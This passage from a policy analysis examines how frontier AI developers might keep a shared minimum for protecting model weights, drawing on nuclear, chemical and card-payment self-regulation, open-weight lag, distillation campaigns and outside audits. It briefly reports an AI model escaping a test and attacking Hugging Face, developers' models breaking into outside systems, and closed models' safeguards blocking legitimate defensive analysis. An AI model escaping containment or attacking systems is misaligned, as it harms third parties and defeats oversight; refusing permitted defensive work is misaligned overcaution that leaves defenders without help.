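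Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company is postponing training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead describes a delay to the release, and says the company will use the time to develop new protections, including against unauthorised hacking. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

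These cases count against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer never accepts a disadvantage while its rivals remain free to race. They are weaker evidence about how developers respond to the risk of theft, because both companies were mainly worried about what their models might do to other people's systems. Tighter networks and permissions do also make weights harder to steal. Both companies had recently seen their own models break into outside systems. A developer that fears another embarrassing incident may tighten its security whatever its rivals do, so the delays do not show that either company trusted the other to follow.

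Amodei believes that when one company adopts a responsible practice, its rivals follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. As an example, he cites Anthropic, which decided on its own to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, before the White House Accord called for similar steps.

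The policies offer some independent support for this. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on dangerous abilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. However, copying a reporting format takes little effort, and weight security is hard to advertise. A recruit can admire a company for admitting outside evaluators, but can't easily tell whether it isolates its weights better than a rival does.

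OpenAI has continued to test its defences, announcing in November that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to attack its systems. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it also asked governments to require all frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A company that has paid for better security has an interest in making its rivals pay too, but it would want the same requirement if it were worried that their weights could be stolen.

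Anthropic must soon decide whether to extend its delay. Johnson reports that Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If Anthropic does so while its rivals keep training, it will have put its own standard ahead of its competitive position for longer than its written policy clearly requires. If it resumes on time, outsiders will need to know what it had achieved by then, because it could make the same announcement whether it had met its goals or resumed for fear of falling behind.

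## Voluntary standards in nuclear power, chemicals and card payments

The AI developers' promises are too recent to show how well a voluntary minimum lasts, but three older industries have each tried to enforce one. US nuclear operators inspect each other, with backing from a regulator. Chemical companies assessed their own compliance for years, while card companies wrote their standard into contracts.

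### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit to which every US nuclear utility belongs. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, attributes INPO's success partly to a shared crisis, a strong leader (W. S. Lee of Duke Power) and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. Ellis used to run INPO, so he is a well-informed source but not a neutral one.

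The utilities acted because an accident at any one plant could ruin them all. This shared risk gave Rees the title of his history of the change, *Hostages of Each Other*. It didn't always make the utilities more open. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear utilities pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

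The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) asks for excellence, which is more than the law requires, and its inspectors deliberately avoid checklists. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO's inspections in 2011, when it studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write and review their report. INPO passes useful lessons on to other utilities without naming the plant.

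INPO also grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and tells them every site's grade. Around 2010, 10 to 15 percent of sites had a 3 or a 4, and a chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the sites with a 1, so most guests don't learn which sites did worst.

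Poor grades also raise a utility's insurance costs. The utilities insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they jointly own and which charges sites with top grades less. The insurer may read the grades at INPO's office but gets no copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. No utility had left by 2011.

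The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can shut down a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where some employees slept during their shifts. INPO tried more inspections, meetings and letters without success. Its concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The case made INPO's reputation, even though peer pressure alone had failed to fix the plant's problems.

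Critics doubt that the regulator was always so firm. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the advocacy group POGO, quotes a senior NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

Over INPO's first three decades, automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and radiation accident rates fell to about a sixth of their 1980s level. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every utility was a member, which leaves no comparison group, and because regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and for depending on the industry's money.

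### Chemicals: a code without a penalty

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

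Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have procedures but set no level of performance. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own targets and could meet them by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

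King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from plants, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

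Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This second result is less secure because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that Responsible Care did harm, but they found no sign that it helped its members improve.

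The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, still fell by nearly half. Members improved steadily, but no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Someone who looked only at members might have credited the programme with their improvement.

Their explanation is that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could no longer easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so a careless company could join, enjoy the better reputation and change little. They also point out that the companies put protecting their reputation ahead of protecting the environment. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish whatever anyone thinks of them, but a polluter suffers mainly if people notice. A trade association can therefore help its members by improving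 public opinion of them without reducing their pollution.

### What outside certification changed

As regulation expanded, the share of Responsible Care's requirements that went beyond the law fell from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent in 2002, according to Quality Digest, which also reports that members argued fiercely about letting outsiders certify them. The association decided to require outside certification. It began in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007, according to an early draft of a study of the change by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). The auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but not that it had reached any particular level of emissions.

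The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, applied a similar method to accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

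A result like this can't rule out a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare. King also writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credits his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The two later studies offer little evidence that the program achieved it on emissions or accidents. The most likely reason is that the auditors had no performance standard to enforce. The White House Accord's auditors could have the same problem.

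### Card payments: a standard enforced by contract

Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. Its twelve main requirements include encrypting card data when it crosses public networks, limiting access to people who need it, logging that access and regularly testing defences. Many of these requirements resemble those at the lower levels of RAND's scale.

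The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the standard but does not enforce it, as its chief technology officer says in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. The card companies enforce it through contracts with banks, which pass the obligation on to the businesses whose payments they handle. Large businesses need a yearly assessment, while small ones can usually fill in a questionnaire. A business that doesn't comply can face fines and ultimately lose the right to take cards. Most of these contracts and fines are private, so outsiders can't tell how often businesses pay fines.

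Compliance started low. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) reports that 11.1 percent of surveyed companies met every requirement in 2013. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives later figures from interim checks, which take place some months before the yearly assessment:

| Year | Met every requirement | Share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
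| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Nearly all of these organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures mostly show how many stopped meeting some requirement afterwards. The fall in 2023 looks worse than it was, because companies were busy preparing for a new version of the standard and the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 63 organisations. Verizon sells these assessments, so it has an interest in showing that companies need help.

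The two columns are compatible because a single lapse counts as a failure. If a list had 250 controls and each was independently in place 99 percent of the time, a company would have all of them in place only 8 percent of the time. If a security minimum for AI developers required every item on a long list, every developer would probably be in breach. The minimum would work better if it separated lapses that could expose model weights from minor ones, and gave developers a short deadline to fix the minor ones.

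The evidence that the standard prevents theft is suggestive but weak. According to Information Security Buzz, none of the organisations whose card data breaches Verizon had investigated by 2017 was fully compliant at the time of the breach. By contrast, around half of the organisations Verizon assessed in 2015 and 2016 were compliant. But investigators look for a failed control after a breach and will usually find one. The breached organisations may also have been less careful in general than the ones that hired Verizon to assess them.

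### Conditions that separate the cases

| | Nuclear plants | Chemicals before 2005 | Card payments | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 26 utilities | About 160 in 1996 | Any business that handles card data | Six in the Forum, six in the Accord |
| Who checks | INPO, with staff from other utilities | Each company | Outside assessors, for large businesses | So far, mostly each company |
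| Who learns of poor results | All the chief executives | The trade association | Banks and card companies | Usually nobody outside |
| Heaviest penalty | Shutdown | Expulsion, never used | Losing the right to take cards | None specified |
| Is the harm visible? | Usually at once | In public emissions data | Often, through fraud | Perhaps never |

A shared reputation helps to explain why companies start a programme, but not whether it works, since the chemical companies also shared a reputation. In a chapter published by the US National Academies, Nash writes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. AI may be becoming such an industry. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects that a disaster at one developer, which Trout calls an "AI Three Mile Island", would damage them all.

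Trout notes that although the law had required nuclear utilities since 1975 to share the cost of any very large accident, they created no effective body to police each other until after the 1979 accident. AI developers have so far behaved similarly, signing the Accord after their own models had broken into outside systems. If this continues, they may not agree on minimum security for model weights until a theft has done visible damage.

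A group of frontier AI developers would easily meet the condition of having few members, since it would include fewer chief executives than INPO's private meetings do. INPO covers every US nuclear operator, but neither the Forum nor the Accord includes every company able to train a frontier model.

They do much worse on visible performance. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made plants report their emissions, and they doubt that such a study would be possible in many other industries. Stolen card numbers lead to fraud, and card companies can look for the shop that the defrauded customers had in common. A thief who runs a stolen model on private hardware may leave no such trail. So outsiders could regularly observe only how well a developer's defences do under inspection or simulated attack, and today developers mostly keep those results to themselves. *Beyond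 Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern AI models in use, notes that some forms of verification mean little unless a trusted third party vouches for them, and pure self-regulation does not supply one.

Private companies can also impose credible penalties. Card companies can threaten a shop because hardly any shop can do without cards. Frontier developers similarly depend on the companies that sell them chips and computing power, which could in principle demand good security in return. But several of those suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build models, so they would be policing their competitors and themselves. The developers also have no insurer like the nuclear utilities', which has access to confidential grades and a reason to charge careless members more. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

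The NRC, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could stop a utility from operating, and INPO could call on it when persuasion failed. Frontier developers in the United States need no licence to train a model, and the government's new task force has not named a penalty. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gives two examples of what can happen when regulators leave oversight to industry. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the SEC's chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Also in 2008, a dam holding coal ash burst in Tennessee after federal regulators had left such waste to the power companies' voluntary plan.

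Of the three industries, chemicals was the only one in which companies faced no serious penalty from anyone, and it was also the one in which researchers looked for an effect from the voluntary standard and did not find one. These examples do not prove that a voluntary minimum must fail without a regulator, and POGO's complaints suggest that the regulator behind INPO was sometimes inattentive.

### Secrets, speed and undetected theft

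*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause catastrophes. The parallel is weaker for protecting model weights.

Ellis gives the main reasons why other industries have struggled to copy INPO. Nuclear utilities mostly served their own regions and competed little, they used nearly identical technology, and they had no trade secrets to protect from each other. A utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling neighbour without losing customers, whereas an AI developer that did the same would help a rival catch up.

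AI developers also compete on speed, and strict security for model weights slows research. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, recovered some of the money they spent on meeting their standard, because a well-run reactor has fewer unplanned shutdowns and sells more electricity. The nuclear case therefore provides little evidence about whether companies will accept a standard that makes them slower than a rival who ignores it. Card security is a closer match because it costs a shop money and brings in few customers. Many businesses fail to maintain it between assessments.

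Inspectors could check how many copies of a model's weights exist, and who can read them, without seeing how the model was trained. Secrecy is therefore a smaller obstacle to inspection than it seems, although developers could hardly let a rival's engineers wander through their research systems, as INPO's visiting inspectors do at power plants. A permanent staff with no ties to any developer could do most of the inspecting instead. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's to get inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, an amount six frontier developers could easily afford.

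Unlike accidents, thieves also adapt to defences. INPO's inspectors could spend years learning what a safe plant looks like, and most of what they learned stayed true. The card industry does face thieves, yet one version of its standard stayed in force for more than five years. A list of security minimums for model weights would go out of date much sooner if AI's hacking ability keeps growing at its recent pace.

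The hardest difference to overcome is that weights can be stolen without anyone noticing. INPO could check its grades against emergency shutdowns, because frequent shutdowns at a highly graded site would have shown that something was wrong with the grading. An inspectorate for AI developers might give a company top marks for years while a foreign intelligence service copied every model the company trained. The inspectorate would need to hire skilled attackers to test the companies it had rated highly, and to change its methods whenever the attackers got in.

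## Open-weight releases and developers outside the pledges

Developers outside the pledge could weaken a shared minimum even if inspectors could prove that every signatory guarded its model weights perfectly. If one of them publishes the weights of a model as good as the guarded ones, anyone can get similar capabilities without stealing them. A developer outside the pledge also avoids the cost of meeting the minimum, so it may gain ground on the signatories. It can also distil a guarded model by training its own model on the guarded model's outputs, which doesn't require access to the weights.

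### Who is outside

Microsoft and Amazon are the most prominent American companies that have not signed the White House Accord. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch where other chief executives agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). As the table shows, the Accord is the only one of the pledges that the two companies have not joined.

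| Developer | White House, 2023 | Forum, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai | No | No | No |

The companies in the bottom row matter most for open-weight models. Chinese developers lead that field, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) notes. Two of the companies, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. But the security controls in those commitments apply to *unreleased* weights, so a company can publish its best model without breaking that part of the promise.

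### How long good security delays access

If open-weight models match a frontier ability L months after a closed model first has it, anyone can then download a model with that ability. Guarding the closed model's weights therefore delays access to the ability by at most L months.

A closed model might be very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and hospitals using it might need four months to find and fix them. If criminals steal the weights on the first day, the hospitals are exposed for all four months. If the weights stay safe and an equivalent open-weight model is released three months later, the hospitals are exposed only for the last month. If the equivalent model is released after twelve months, the hospitals finish eight months before criminals can download it. Good security helps in both cases, but with a three-month lag it can't protect the hospitals until they finish the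 repairs.

Thieves also gain less from stealing a model's weights when a comparable open-weight model follows sooner. If they steal the weights two months after the model appears, they get a one-month head start on the public when the lag is three months, and a ten-month head start when it is twelve.

Most measurements of how far open-weight models lag compare release dates, so they understate the value of guarding the weights. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the weights are worth stealing during that time too, and a measured lag of three months means up to six months of protection. The lag itself also depends on security, because a thief who published a model's stolen weights would eliminate the lag for that model.

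### The measured lag

The newest measurement comes from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability as of 16 October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. If that lag holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 will be available to download by June or July 2027.

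The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar figure in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares an earlier model, GLM-5.2, with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, which require a long series of steps, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

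The lag differs between abilities:

| Ability | Measured by | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |

No comparable figure exists for help with biological weapons, which many of the companies' policies treat as the most urgent danger. AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

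The shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of about four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index of general ability, level with a closed model that was 3.4 months older. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Just after closed models make a large jump, the lag can look short because it is too early to tell how long open-weight models will take to match it.

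Anthropic has suggested that the gap in hacking is smaller. In late September it warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). If Anthropic meant the first version of Mythos, which dates from April, the lag was about four months at most, because GLM-5.3 was in use by August. Epoch AI's estimate is more reliable because it applies one index to every model and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. But a developer planning its security should allow for either lag.

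### What the lag does to the incentive to comply

A short lag also gives developers less reason to keep a security pledge. If the public can soon download an equivalent model, a theft harms the developer less, and misuse of the stolen model adds less to the harm that would have happened anyway.

The earlier example of two developers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that with a twelve-month lag, the victim of a theft loses an extra 10 and both developers lose 5 through misuse, and that these losses shrink in proportion to the lag. Everything else stays the same, including the cost of 3 for meeting the minimum.

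| Lag | Kind of game |
|---|---|
| More than about 11.5 months | Compliance always best |
| 10 to 11.5 months | Assurance game |
| 5 to 10 months | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Less than 5 months | Deadlock |

With a twelve-month lag, each developer would meet the minimum without a pledge. With a three-month lag, each loses 3 if both comply but 1.8 if neither does, so neither wants a pledge. With Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both want the pledge but each gains by cheating on it.

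These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and changing them would move the boundaries. The losses probably don't shrink quite in proportion, since a rival that steals the weights may learn something about how the developer built the model that it couldn't learn from an equivalent model. Still, it seems that the faster open-weight models catch up, the more a minimum has to rely on penalties rather than on developers' own interest in preventing theft.

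### What outsiders gain by not paying

An open-weight developer may want to protect a model's weights before release, but once it has published them, it has very little left to guard and no reason to keep paying for strict protection.

A developer outside the pledges can also put pressure on the companies that pay for security by charging lower prices. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a popular ranking of text models and sold for much less than its American rivals, Axios reports. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Security can explain very little of this difference, which probably comes mostly from model size and sellers' margins. But cheap alternatives limit what a closed developer can charge, and so how much it can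 spend on security.

A modest security minimum should not let developers outside the pledges overtake those that accept it, although a very disruptive one could. By the arithmetic Brundage used for closed rivals, a developer with a six-month lead that accepts a 10 percent slowdown would take five years to lose that lead, if both developers otherwise advanced at the same speed. A 50 percent slowdown would use it up in one year.

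### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company can distil a model as a customer, by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers. A developer could therefore reach SL5 and still have much of its model's capability copied.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax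 redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The numbers Anthropic published in September were much larger, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports:

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
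| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't show who was most active. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had given a far lower figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either the campaign grew greatly that summer or Anthropic had missed much of it.

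Others have made similar accusations. The US government alleged in July that Moonshot had covertly copied an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and had used banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale. The three US agencies that issued that month's warning added that the Chinese government was probably aware of such campaigns.

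*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the agencies' claims. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, compared Anthropic's complaints to kicking away the ladder.

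The specific allegation is that the companies used false accounts to get around a ban, and the charge of a double standard doesn't address that. The charge still has some force, because American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Anthropic also agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and uses it on its own models.

Anthropic's counts show how much data left its servers, but nobody outside the accused companies knows how much distillation helped their models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks it clearly contributed to K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". He points out that K3 is a very large model and that its preliminary score is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

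Not every developer outside the pledges distils its rivals' models. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly forbade its researchers to do so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

Developers can also defend themselves against distillation. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, and that the filters could block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. If that lasts, and if distillation partly explains why open-weight models catch up so quickly, their lag should grow and weight security should become more valuable. A shared minimum could include such safeguards, since a distiller that one developer shuts out can turn to another with a similar model. US export controls do not currently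 cover distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

A company can distill only a model it can query, so a rival that wants to copy an unreleased model has to break in or recruit an insider. Weight security therefore matters most for unreleased models, which the 2023 commitments were also meant to protect.

### The case for openness

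Supporters of open-weight models focus more on their benefits than on whether they weaken other developers' security. Anyone can run the models on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt them to a particular job, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Outsiders can also study them closely. AISI warns about the risks but also lists these benefits, and it uses open-weight models for some of its safety research.

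The best example of an open-weight model helping defenders came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, was under attack and tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work. It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, which helped to stop the attack. OpenAI then revealed that the attacker was one of its own closed models, which had escaped from a test.

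Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, and SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Hugging Face, Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM and Red Hat among the founding partners. The alliance wants defenders to have open frontier tools they can trust and control. Its founders have commercial reasons to support this goal, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and several others build products on open software. These interests don't make their argument wrong, and the companies that want to restrict open-weight models have commercial interests too. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against such models unless they saw them as serious competition.

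Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because a skilled security team like Hugging Face's can use a new model at once, but most organisations don't have such a team.

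Helping defenders also doesn't require publishing everything. Closed developers could give verified defenders less restricted versions of their models, which would have solved Hugging Face's problem. But defenders would then depend on a company's permission in an emergency, which the alliance's members want to avoid.

### Rules written with the largest companies

Supporters of openness also object that large companies help write the rules and end up with rules that suit them. The dispute over the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models shows why. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it to selected companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked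 for its release, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies while everyone else has to guess what it says.

The origin of the Accord supports the same complaint. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the lunch at which the companies agreed to it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The Accord requires an outside auditor and an independent board committee, which are a small expense for companies of that size but could be a heavy one for a start-up.

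The complaint is a stronger argument against secrecy than against a minimum. A small developer can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, but the Accord binds only its signatories, so it doesn't yet stop anyone from competing. Huang's company also launched the alliance for open tools. A minimum for weight security could apply only to developers with models near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. But if a government made it compulsory for all such models, it would in effect forbid publishing their weights, so open-weight developers have good reason to want a say before that happens.

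So far, the framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models. The government therefore reviews some closed models for hacking risk, while GLM-5.3 is available for anyone to download without a similar review.

### The strongest models are still closed

Defenders of a shared minimum can reply that open-weight models have not yet caught up in hacking, the ability that matters most here. Anyone who wants the newest abilities without the developer's safeguards still has to steal a closed model. In AISI's tests, which began in 2023, the most capable hacking models have always been closed. Some companies known for publishing their weights now hold back strong models too. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists its newer Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba likewise offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service.

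This reply is convincing when applied to attackers who need the best model, such as a state trying to catch up, and to the first months after a dangerous ability appears. AISI describes those months as time for defenders to prepare by using closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have models as good. Protecting that time is worthwhile only if defenders use it to prepare.

The argument is much less convincing when applied to attackers who can manage with an older model. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, so a gang that wants to do this doesn't need to steal a model from Anthropic.

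A minimum could require the strictest protection only for models clearly ahead of anything the public can download. With open-weight models lagging by six to seven months, that would mean unreleased models and the most recent releases. Developers could relax the most disruptive restrictions on older models, which would make the agreement cheaper to comply with. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when an open-weight model had caught up, because every signatory would save money by concluding that it had.

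## Outside audits, customers and law as ways to hold a minimum in place

An outside auditor could make that decision and also tell each developer whether its rivals meet the minimum. But a developer that fails an audit loses nothing unless its customers, its insurer or a government acts on the result.

### Confirming a level without publishing the weaknesses

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a detailed plan for such audits, which would cover the theft of model weights along with other risks. Auditors would see confidential material, and the company would publish a summary or a redacted report. The full report would go to its board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. (Some of the plan's co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems,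 so they stand to gain from it.)

On RAND's scale, an audit for SL3 might have three stages:

1. **Inspection.** The auditors list every copy of the weights, read the access logs and interview staff. They read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises and take no copies away.
2. **Attack.** Testers try to steal a dummy file that the company stores exactly as it stores its weights. They try from outside, and again with an ordinary employee's login, because SL3 covers insiders too.
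3. **Statement.** The auditors sign a short public statement of the level met, the systems covered and the date. It lists changes that would cancel it, such as a move to a new data centre, but no weaknesses.

Listing every copy of a model's weights is hard. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may defend its public service well but leave its weight storage exposed, or give custom weights to a customer who keeps them in another data centre. They also want auditors to check how the company has used its computing power, because a gap in those records could mean an undisclosed training run that produced more weights.

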